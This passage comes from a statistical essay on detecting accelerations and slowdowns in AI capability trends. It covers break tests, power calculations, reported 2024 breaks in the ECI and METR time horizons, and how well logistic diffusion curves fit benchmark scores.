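The two year-end gains in the September 2026 edition of the ECI, 16.5 and 12.4 points, have a standard deviation of 2.9, so assuming 3 is not pessimistic. Moving o1's release date by fifteen days raises the standard deviation to 5.6.

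Waiting a second year helps because the average of two new gains is less noisy than one. The last factor becomes √(1/2 + 1/4). If the noise estimate is again 3, the average of the two new gains must fall short by 5.5 points when the estimate uses all six gains, or by 6.1 points when it uses only the four earlier ones. Using all six gives a more precise estimate but assumes that the noise stayed the same after the suspected break.

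Farmer and Lafond derived a more general version to put error bars on cost forecasts. For a forecast τ years ahead, the error divided by s·√(τ + τ²/m) follows the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The τ term comes from the accumulation of new shocks, and the τ²/m term from the error in the estimated average gain. With τ = 2 and m = 4, a series must end 12.2 points below its forecast to pass, which is the same 6.1 points a year.

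The formula also assumes that gains follow a bell curve. A frontier series only roughly satisfies this, because its gains can't be negative.

### How many slowdowns the test would miss

The cutoff limits false alarms to 5%, but the test must also detect real slowdowns. Suppose the true rate halves from 15 points a year to 7.5, with noise of 3. After one year, the test has a power of about 53%, so it misses almost half of such slowdowns. After two years the power is 71%, or 76% with the noise estimated from all six gains. If the rate falls by only a quarter, the power is just over one in five after one year and about one in three after two.

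The number of earlier gains matters a great deal at first:

| Earlier gains | Shortfall needed in one new year, if s = 3 | Chance of detecting a halving after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2 points | 25% |
| 3 | 10.1 | 42% |
| 4 | 7.9 | 53% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 59% |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | 80% |

With two earlier gains and s = 3, a complete halt would fall short by only 15 points, which is not enough to pass the test. The power in that row is above zero only because the two gains are sometimes close together by chance, which makes s too small. In the last row, the test misses one halving in five even with perfect knowledge of the past, because the new year is noisy too.

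A forecaster can improve these odds by estimating the noise from several comparable series. With 20 degrees of freedom instead of three, the required shortfall drops from 7.9 points to 5.8 and the power rises to about 70%. The forecaster can also accept more false alarms. With three degrees of freedom and a false alarm rate of 20%, a shortfall of 3.3 points is enough, and the test detects about 89% of halvings. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts further investigation, but too high if it leads to an announcement that AI progress has slowed.

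In Farmer and Lafond's data on other technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier, which suggests that s = 3 may be too low for a series rising by 15 points a year. Transistor costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year with a standard deviation of 0.24, nearly half the rate. The same ratio here would give an s of about 7 and raise the one-year shortfall needed to 19 points. One year could never be enough, because the largest possible shortfall is the usual 15-point gain.

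### Good and bad years that come in runs

The calculation so far treats each year's shock as independent. Technology data often violate this assumption, because slow years tend to follow other slow years. Statisticians call this positive autocorrelation, and it makes two low gains in a row weaker evidence of a change of slope than they appear.

Farmer and Lafond allowed for autocorrelation by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next, n(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t − 1). Their forecast errors matched a θ of 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring gains. When they ignored the carry-over, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the real ones. With θ = 0.63, the two-year shortfall in the example rises from 6.1 points a year to about 7.2, though the formula is only approximate for such a short series. Positive autocorrelation also makes neighbouring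 gains more alike, so s tends to understate the real spread.

Some of the carry-over may come from how people compile yearly data. Averaging a random walk with independent shocks over each year gives consecutive yearly gains a correlation of about a quarter, so gains in yearly averages are less independent than gains between year-end records.

Benchmark series also have a source of negative autocorrelation. When a release slips from December to January, the first year's gain falls and the next year's rises by the same amount. It is unclear which effect is larger, and six values are too few to estimate it. Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with longer series and used one θ for all 53 technologies. A forecaster can run the test with θ at 0 and again at 0.63, and distrust a slowdown that passes the test only at 0.

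### Two lines instead of one

Economists more often test for a break by fitting lines to the scores themselves. The Chow test compares one straight line through all the data with two separate lines, one before a chosen date and one after. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (2026), a study of ancient trade, gives the statistic as

F = [(RSS_full − RSS_before − RSS_after)/k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after)/(n − 2k)].

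RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total of the squared distances between the points and the line. There are n points, and each line has k = 2 parameters, a level and a slope. F is large when splitting the line removes much more error than we would expect by chance.

For example, in the six yearly scores 100, 116, 130, 138, 144 and 152, the best-fit line through the first three rises by 15 points a year, and the best-fit line through the last three rises by 7. One line through all six leaves a residual sum of squares of 69.9, while the two separate lines together leave 1.3. The F statistic is 51, well above the 5% cutoff of 19.0.

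If the second score is 118 and the fifth is 142, the two slopes are still 15 and 7, but the points lie three times as far from their lines. F drops to 6.0, and chance alone would produce a value this large 14% of the time. The fitted slope has more than halved, but the test does not come close to confirming a change. The cutoff is so high because fitting two lines uses four of the six degrees of freedom, leaving only two to measure the noise. With eight points, the cutoff would be 6.9.

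The ordinary Chow test assumes that scores scatter around fixed lines, but a random walk can easily drift into a shape that resembles two lines. The test also responds to changes in level, so a stricter marking rule could produce a large F statistic even if the rate of progress stayed the same. The two slopes therefore need to be checked separately from the test result.

### Searching for the break date

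The cutoff of 19.0 applies only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* meets this condition by taking its main dates, 260 and 310 CE, from the historical record. An AI forecaster could meet it by choosing a date because of a known event, such as a change in how developers train their models. But people usually suspect a break because the chart seems to bend, and they test the date where the bend is sharpest. The cutoff doesn't apply to a date chosen this way, because some date will have the largest F even in pure noise.

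In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating F at every possible date and taking the largest value, now known as sup-F. Donald Andrews worked out suitable cutoffs in 1993, which are much higher than the ordinary ones. For a model with seven parameters, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012) gives a 1% cutoff of 26.72, compared with an ordinary cutoff of about 18.5 on the same scale.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI models with human experts at choosing research experiments, shows how much searching for the break date matters when there are few models. It scanned the release dates of 17 models for a break, keeping at least three models on each side. The largest F for one of its measures was 7.2, a value that noise would reach less than 1% of the time at a date chosen beforehand. To allow for the search, *TasteVal* generated 3,000 artificial series with no break by resampling the residuals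 from a single fitted line, and ran the same scan on each. About 12% reached 7.2 somewhere, so the apparent break was not significant.

Searching for the break date also makes the size of the change less certain. For another measure that did pass the test, *TasteVal* estimated the doubling time after the break. The 95% interval for that estimate was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the break date held fixed, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when the search was repeated for each resampled series.

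Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) explains that their method tries every way of dividing the series into segments and picks the break dates that leave the smallest squared error. The analyst sets a minimum segment length, which was 10 months in that study of monthly car registrations. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) requires at least 10 observations for its version of the Bai–Perron test and 20 for its Chow test, so a six-value series is too short for either.

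With six points, a search for a break has only one place to divide the series, because two points always fit a line perfectly and each side therefore needs at least three. This rules out a separate line for the latest two years, where a forecaster most wants to find a break. A longer series doesn't fully remove this problem. McCracken, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, studied tests for a shift in level near the beginning or end of a series and found that they sometimes need large samples to have reasonable power.

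### Letting a formula choose the shape

Analysts of AI trends often use piecewise regression, which joins the two lines at the break:

y(t) = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T).

A model of two straight lines that meet at the break has four parameters: the starting level a, the old slope b, the change in slope d and the break date T. Fitting it to six points leaves two degrees of freedom, compared with four for a single straight line. A model that requires the lines to meet needs one fewer parameter than one that allows a sudden jump in level, but a real jump can then appear as a false change of slope.

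The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, so analysts need a way to penalise its extra parameters. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + q·ln(n),

where q is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC wins. With six points, the bent line wins if it reduces the squared error by at least 45%.

Random scatter around a straight line gives a reduction of 45% or more in about 22% of six-point series, even when the break date is fixed in advance. Searching over dates can only raise that percentage. With 18 points, the required reduction is 27%, and noise produces it at a fixed date only 3% of the time. BIC is a large-sample approximation and does not guarantee a particular false alarm rate, so a BIC result favoring a bend in six yearly values is weak evidence.

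A permutation test deals with false alarms more directly. In joinpoint regression, which researchers use to find bends in cancer rates, the analyst fits a straight line and a line with a bend, and records how much the bend improves the fit. The analyst then randomly reassigns the distances from the straight line to different years and repeats the whole search, usually thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled series in which the improvement is at least as large. This works at small sample sizes, but it doesn't increase the power. Shuffling also destroys any runs of good and bad years, so the test will still produce too many breaks if the noise is autocorrelated.

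Dropping data points is a useful check on a fitted bend, but it does not replace a false alarm rate. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* applied BIC to METR's time horizons, then repeated the fit several thousand times, each time with a random 20% of the points removed. The middle half of the estimated break dates fell within about eleven weeks in early 2024, but the central 90% ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. With a range that wide, a forecaster could easily attribute the break to the wrong cause. The reduced series also share most of their data, so they may agree on a bend that arose by chance.

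A commenter on the post objected that BIC was arbitrary and suggested starting with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line. BIC can be used to update those odds roughly. If the bent line's BIC is better by Δ points, the odds of a break are multiplied by about e^(Δ/2). A 4-point difference multiplies them by about 7.4, which turns odds of 4 to 1 against a break into slightly less than 2 to 1 in favour.

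Epoch AI added a check that is closer to what forecasters do. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, measured how well each one predicted the later scores, then extended the early part by one observation and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their error over the next six months. This protects against curves that only fit the past, but the results still depend on which curves are tested. Five of the eight steepen over time, which is sensible for a study of acceleration, but someone looking for a slowdown would need to add curves that flatten.

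### Testing again every year

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. A forecaster who tests each new gain against all the earlier ones for five years has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. Checking four independent benchmarks once gives a 19% chance. Revised editions of an index add chances to find a break, even if no new models have come out.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, but this makes each test too strict for a short series. Five tests would each get a 1% rate. With four earlier gains and s = 3, the required shortfall then rises to 15.2 points. The average gain was 15, so even a year with no progress would not meet that threshold. It is usually better to wait two or three years and run one test at 5%. A forecaster should decide this in advance and count every series and edition that the test covers.

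### A simulation with a known break

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measured both errors for a method of this kind by applying it to artificial data. They simulated models whose underlying capability rose at a steady rate and then accelerated by a known factor, for example at the start of 2027. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, with noise in both capability and difficulty, and kept only scores within set limits, such as 5% to 95%.

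The researchers then treated the capabilities as unknown and estimated them from the scores, using the same stitching method they use on real benchmarks. They fitted two joined line segments, mainly to the frontier models, estimating the break date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier slope exceeded a threshold.

At a realistic level of noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, with similar results for factors of 2, 4 and 8.

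The researchers also ran the method on data with no acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The high false alarm rate is probably connected to how quickly the method detects breaks. Two or three months after a break, there is little data from which to estimate the new slope, so the ratio of the slopes varies widely. A fixed threshold for the ratio doesn't account for this variation, whereas an F or t test does. If some of the quick detections were due to chance, that would also help explain why the method detected larger accelerations hardly any faster.

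Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rate has doubled, and the method always detects a doubling. With a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability of a doubling only to 23%. With the lowest false alarm rate in the simulation, 14%, the probability would rise to 44%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They describe it as ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing, a branch of statistics for testing data repeatedly as they accumulate, might improve it.

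The speed also depends on having many models. One example in the paper has 600 models over ten years, or 60 a year, and the researchers list settings from 40 to 120 a year. At those rates, three months of data would include 10 to 30 new models. A forecaster with one value a year would have at most one new value in the same period.

Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, and a slowdown would probably take longer to detect. Doubling a rate of 14 points a year adds 14, while halving it removes only 7, so the series takes twice as long to move a given distance from its old line. A slowdown also brings fewer new records, so there is less frontier data after the break. Repeating the simulation with a halved rate would measure the difference, and it would be worth doing before using this method to detect slowdowns.

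### The global warming "hiatus"

Climate scientists have long argued publicly about whether yearly data showed a slowdown in warming. After 1998, global temperatures seemed to rise more slowly for over a decade, which many people called a "hiatus" or "pause". According to Eco-Business' *Warming slowdown dismissed by top scientist*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had seemed to accept a short-term slowdown, while the American agency NOAA found no evidence of one.

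Much of this was due to the start year. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot, and a line that starts at a high point has a lower slope. The same thing can easily happen with benchmark scores. If the underlying trend is exactly 15 points a year but the first score is 6 points too high, a line fitted to the first three yearly scores rises by 12 points a year, and one fitted to the first five rises by 13.8. The effect on the ECI is mild. Its record rose by only 12.4 points in 2025, against a fitted rate of 14, because it started from o1, which was 1.6 points above the trend line.

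Choosing a start year after looking at the chart is a search for a break date, so it needs the stricter cutoffs. In *Global temperature evolution*, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017) found no period with a significantly reduced rate of warming, and no significant acceleration in the three record-hot years from 2014 to 2016. The data were consistent with a steady trend since the 1970s plus ordinary variation. An outside scientist, commenting for the Science Media Centre, agreed that warming was relatively slow in the 2000s but considered this unexceptional given the noise.

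Some of the apparent slowdown in warming also came from the measurements. RealClimate (2017) describes how a revised temperature record showed more warming in the recent decade, and a separate study by Hausfather and others confirmed the result. Forecasters using an index that its owner re-estimates should repeat their tests on each new edition before trusting a change of slope in the latest values.

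The climate researchers found no significant change in the rate of warming, but Climate Change Post's *No slowdown, no acceleration* notes that there may have been changes too small to stand out from the noise. The researchers had more than 40 yearly values since the 1970s. A forecaster who finds no significant slowdown in six yearly values has learned much less, and should report the power of the test along with its result.

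## Trend breaks reported in AI capability data since 2024

Researchers have reported several changes in the rate of AI progress since 2024, and the best-documented are all accelerations. Most of the evidence concerns one change in 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. A newer benchmark of research skill has a second break, in December 2025.

### The 2024 break in the ECI

Epoch AI looked for a break in an extended version of the ECI that runs from December 2021 to December 2025. The regular index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark results, so for this study Epoch lowered the minimum for those models from four results to three. Of the 149 models, 17 set a record. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3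 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

The 90% intervals are wide, running from 6 to 11 points a year for the old rate, from 13 to 18 for the new one, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line's BIC is 3.4 points lower than the straight line's, which Epoch AI converts into a Bayes factor of 5.7. A forecaster who started at 4 to 1 against a break would end at about 1.4 to 1 in favour. The study didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so its results can't distinguish a sudden acceleration from a gradual one.

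The old rate of 8.3 points a year depends on very few models. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those fall within 97 days, between Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The record rose by 14.6 points in those 97 days, then by only 8 points in the almost two years up to Claude 3 Opus, or about 4 points a year. The old rate combines both periods, so a series that started with GPT-3.5 would have a much lower old rate and a larger acceleration. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

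One of the 17 records is the misdated score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which this edition places in May 2024. The error makes little difference here. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130.0 replaces it as the next record, the best break date moves about a month later and the two rates become roughly 8 and 16 points a year.

Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to real data as well as to simulations, and in the real data they found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 of their units per year before the break and 0.689 per year after it. This is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for a detection. On their fitted relation between capability and time horizons, the change is equivalent to horizons doubling every 3.3 months instead of every 6.4.

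Missing the threshold is weak evidence about whether the acceleration was real. If the rate had exactly doubled, random error would put the estimated ratio below 2 about half the time. But this result adds little to the ECI result, because the index uses the same stitching method and much of the same data, so the two are best counted as one finding.

### Whether reasoning models caused it

The estimated break in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, and its 90% interval ends in August, also before the release. The way the lines were fitted may explain the early date, so the timing does not necessarily rule out reasoning models as the cause.

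Epoch AI's September 2026 edition fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning, and doesn't require the lines to meet. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line was 4.7 points higher on the day o1-mini came out, so the new models brought a jump in level as well as a steeper slope. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A fit that forces its two lines to meet can't represent the jump, so it puts the bend months too early.

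The models without reasoning complicate this explanation. Their record score rose by 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the following year, which ended with GPT-4.5. Progress therefore seems to have sped up in early 2024 even among models without reasoning, a change that a single trend line of 6 points a year doesn't show. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, and if it is too high, the difference between the two years is smaller.

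The scores alone can't show what caused the trend break. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more computing power when running models, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models generate reasoning before answering. The cause matters to forecasters because the gains from these changes may run out at different times.

### METR's doubling times

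METR estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimate with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time is shorter for later starting years with both sets of tasks.

| Models released from | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
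| 2019 | 196 days (interval 162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure reuses the original estimates for pre-2023 models, which METR did not retest. Under steady exponential growth, the starting year would make no systematic difference, but the figures in each column get smaller from top to bottom, which points to an acceleration. Every model in the bottom row is also in the two rows above it, so the differences between rows are smaller than the difference between the early and late periods. METR gives no interval for the 2024 figures.

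The columns also differ, although they cover mostly the same models. From 2023 onwards, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. With the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

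A later correction had a smaller effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the statistical model reduced the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If horizons doubled every 89 days for two years and only the final value fell by 20%, the doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days, because the cut would remove about a third of one doubling out of roughly eight. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, lists fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026. The estimate for the period since 2023 has changed little since January.

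Over shorter periods the data are much weaker. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its result, even unintentionally, by training on similar work. One of the original METR paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), still believes in the core results but says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

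METR's way of presenting the trend would also be slow to reveal a slowdown. Suppose horizons doubled every 89 days in 2024 and 2025, then every 178 days throughout 2026. At the end of 2026, a line fitted to evenly spaced models from the start of 2024 would still give a doubling time of about 102 days, only 15% longer than before, even though progress had run at half speed for a year. A forecaster watching for a slowdown needs a moving window, such as the latest 18 months, even though its estimates are noisier.

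### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader comparison designed to avoid relying on one index or one kind of curve. It covered four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the series back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, using the revised tasks
- a mathematics index that combines results on individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks
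- an index built from WeirdML V2.

The last two use the same kind of statistical model as the ECI to place AI models on a common scale. For WeirdML, Epoch also adjusted the scores for guessing floors and for ceilings below 100%.

The researchers prepared each series in four ways. The first used only models that set a record on release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third gave a value for every day by holding each record flat until the next one. The fourth also gave daily values but drew a straight line between records, which prevents a busy release schedule from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held under all four.

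They then fitted eight curves to each series, with y as the score and t as the time in years:

| Curve | Form | Could it represent a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for models with and without reasoning | Only at the change from one group to the other |
| Piecewise line | A straight line, or two joined lines if BIC prefers them | Yes, at one break |
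| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t), with c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), with c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

The researchers fitted each curve to an expanding early part of a series and compared how well the curves predicted the later scores. The first forecasts started in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers recorded errors for the next observation and for the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen six months in advance as the main comparison.

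Finally, the researchers checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations. They removed each observation in turn or, for daily series, each consecutive block of 10% of the data. They counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

The reasoning split gave the best forecasts for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters for longer forecasts because the reasoning split continues at a constant rate, while the hyperbola reaches infinity on a finite date.

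The researchers included the reasoning split in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had become a separate group. No forecaster would have known this in mid-2024. The researchers fitted each curve without the later scores, but they could see those scores when choosing which curves to compare. The split's success is therefore good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence that this procedure would have forecast the change.

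On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Progress there may not have sped up, because the benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and gives them no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Alternatively, the series may have too little data for a good chance of detecting a break, since it includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era. Its first forecasts also began in January 2025, after the first reasoning models had come out, so no forecast had to cross the suspected break.

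The choice of curves limits how well this exercise could detect slowdowns. Six of the eight can only be straight or bend upwards. If a series slowed gradually, the quadratic and the log-augmented line would reduce to the straight line, because their limits on c prevent them from bending downwards. The straight line could then be selected, as it was on WeirdML, and the result would be "no acceleration" even if progress was slowing.

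The two exceptions would not help much in detecting a slowdown in 2026. The reasoning split fits one line to all reasoning models, so it cannot show a change in trend among them. The piecewise line, as Epoch describes it, has at most one break, and on three of the measures that break would probably fall at the 2024 acceleration. Detecting a later slowdown would require allowing at least two breaks or using a series that starts after 2024.

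### A second break in research skill

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, reports a more recent acceleration in a narrower skill. Its benchmark has eight AI research problems. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same separate model writes the code in every run. The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2.

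A search for a trend break across 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, found the best fit at 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards. The largest F value was 26.5, and fewer than one in a thousand artificial series without a break reached that value. Allowing the trend line to change at that date raised the share of variation explained from 82% to 96%.

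The new doubling time is uncertain because the data after the break cover less than ten months. Its 95% interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months widens to 1.7 to 5.0 when each resampled dataset is allowed its own break date. The break falls at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of those datasets, and at GPT-5.4, three months later, in another 20%. The old doubling time is even less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the models came before the break. Even so, when the two newest models were removed, 82% of resampled datasets still contained a break, and the figure was at least 91% in every other check.

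The performance multiplier, a second measure from the same runs, showed no significant break. It compares the final scores of the model and the expert, regardless of how quickly they reached them, and it doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both measures are reasonable, but they respond very differently to small improvements. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30.

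Steady improvement in results can appear as an acceleration when measured in computing time, because scores usually rise more slowly as a run goes on. When the expert's curve is nearly flat, a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. The compute multiplier is still the right quantity for estimating how much research a fixed number of chips will produce, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying ability began to improve faster in December 2025.

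The ECI had no matching break. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on the same day as GPT-5.2, scored within about a tenth of a point of Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models. When *TasteVal* plotted its compute multiplier against the ECI instead of the date, the break remained. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after it. The change was specific to this skill, or to how the benchmark measures it, so it should not count as a second general acceleration.

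### How far the measures corroborate each other

The four measures are only partly independent. FrontierMath and WeirdML both contribute to the ECI, and the mathematics index also uses FrontierMath. METR's horizons are the most independent of the four because METR designs and runs its own tasks. Agreement between the ECI and METR is therefore stronger evidence than the count of three measures out of four.

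That agreement is only approximate. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to an earlier set of METR's horizons and found an acceleration of 40% in October 2024, compared with about 90% in April 2024 for the ECI. METR's later estimates suggest a larger acceleration, but much of that difference comes from its revised tasks.

Ho and colleagues could predict time horizons well from their capability scores, but this does not show that the two series bent at the same time. Both rise over the years, and any two rising series tend to be strongly correlated. The dates and sizes of the breaks are better evidence, and they agree only loosely.

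The measures also share a bias in subject matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its estimates as based on software tasks, and Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. AI companies have targeted these fields, where computers can check answers, so progress in writing or management may have accelerated less.

Subject matter does not fully explain the acceleration, though, because WeirdML also consists of programming tasks and has no detectable acceleration. If this is not just due to a lack of data, the gains may also depend on tools and repeated attempts. The evidence supports a real acceleration around 2024 in mathematics and in software work with tools, but does not establish how widely it spread.

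The shared bias could also create a false appearance of a general slowdown. If companies moved their training effort from mathematics and code to other kinds of work, the ECI and METR's horizons could both rise more slowly while AI in general kept improving at the old rate. The agreement between the two measures would then be misleading, and only a measure from another field would reveal the error.

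### The 2024 break in year-end values

A forecaster with one value a year would have had a harder time finding the 2024 break. These are the year-end records from the edition in which Epoch AI found it:

| Year | Record on 31 December | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 109.0 | – |
| 2022 | 118.6 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 154.0 | 11.7 |

At the end of 2024, the forecaster has two earlier gains, with an average of 8.4 points and a standard deviation of 1.7. Under a random walk, the new gain would have to exceed 21.6 points to pass a one-sided 5% test for an acceleration. The actual gain was 16.5 points, about twice the earlier average, so it does not pass the test.

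By the end of 2025, the last two gains average 14.1 points. If the noise is estimated from all four gains, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If the forecaster instead assumes random scatter around fixed lines and fits two lines that meet at the end of 2023, the rates are 8.8 and 14.0 points a year and the chance falls to 4.8%. The break therefore passes the 5% test only under the second assumption, and the 4.8% figure is valid only if the forecaster chose the end of 2023 in advance.

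The bent line has a better BIC than the straight line by about 5 points, but this is not decisive. With only five values, a bent line would have the better BIC in 31% of series that were really straight, even with the date of the bend fixed.

The result also depends on o1's release date. If o1 had come out fifteen days later, the last two gains would have been 10.6 and 17.6. The chances would rise to 13% under the random walk and 8% under fixed lines, so the break would fail both tests. Measurement error also makes the gain for 2022 very uncertain, because the 2021 value, which belongs to Google's GLaM model, has a 90% interval from 89 to 116.

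Another year of data would probably help. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, a gain of 14.8 points over the 2025 record in the same edition. Adding that gain to the four above would lower the chance under a random walk to about 3%. An acceleration that began in April 2024 would then pass the more cautious test after two years and nine months. With the later date for o1, the chance would be 6%, and the acceleration would not yet pass.

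A slowdown would be no easier to detect. If 2026 ends on the trend line, the forecaster will have three gains from the faster period, averaging 14.3 points. The same test would then detect a slowdown only if the 2027 gain were below 6.2 points. If the rate halved to 7 points a year on 1 January 2027, the year-end scores would still not show it twelve months later.

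## Where logistic curves from diffusion research fail on benchmark scores

The logistic curve has a long record of describing how new technologies spread, but benchmark scores lack most of the features that make it work there. A forecaster with one value a year may wait two years or more before a statistical test can confirm a slowdown. Fitting an S-shaped curve, usually the logistic, seems to avoid this wait because the curve has a ceiling and a date when growth starts to slow, even if the scores are still climbing.

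### How the curve arises from adoption

Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic equation in 1838 as a model of population growth. Economists and engineers later used it to study diffusion, the spread of an innovation among the people who might use it. In 1957 Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry applied the same curve to cases where a new technology replaces an old one, such as synthetic fibres replacing natural ones.

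Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, derive the curve from word of mouth. Suppose K farmers could use a new seed and N of them already do. The others hear about it from users, so each one's chance of switching in a given year is proportional to N. There are K − N farmers left to switch, so the number of users grows at the rate

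dN/dt = b·N·(K − N),

where b measures how often contact with a user leads someone to switch. Growth is slow at first because few people can spread the word, and slow at the end because few people are left to hear it.

Writing y for N, L for K and k for b·K turns this into the standard form:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y.

Here y' is the rate of growth and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows exponentially at the rate k. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

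y(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the inflection date, at which y reaches half the ceiling and growth is fastest. Rearranging gives ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀), so logits that allow for the ceiling L lie on a straight line over time.

In 1969 Frank Bass extended the logistic model to include people who adopt without waiting for others. His model has three parameters: the size of the market m, a coefficient p for innovators and a coefficient q for imitators (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting*). If F is the share of the market that has already bought the product, then F' = (p + qF)(1 − F). With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, for example, sales peak after about six years, when 46% of the market has bought the product. Setting p to zero gives the logistic curve.

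### What a benchmark lacks

In these applications, a forecaster can usually set L before fitting the curve, by counting the farms in a state or the households in a country, which leaves only k and t₀ to estimate. The number of people who have adopted a product is also a running total, so one slow month has little effect on it.

Some series should not be fitted as running totals. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend fitting cumulative sales for a new product, because its market will eventually fill up, but not for something that will stay in use, such as the internet. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitted Microsoft's revenue both ways and got very different forecasts.

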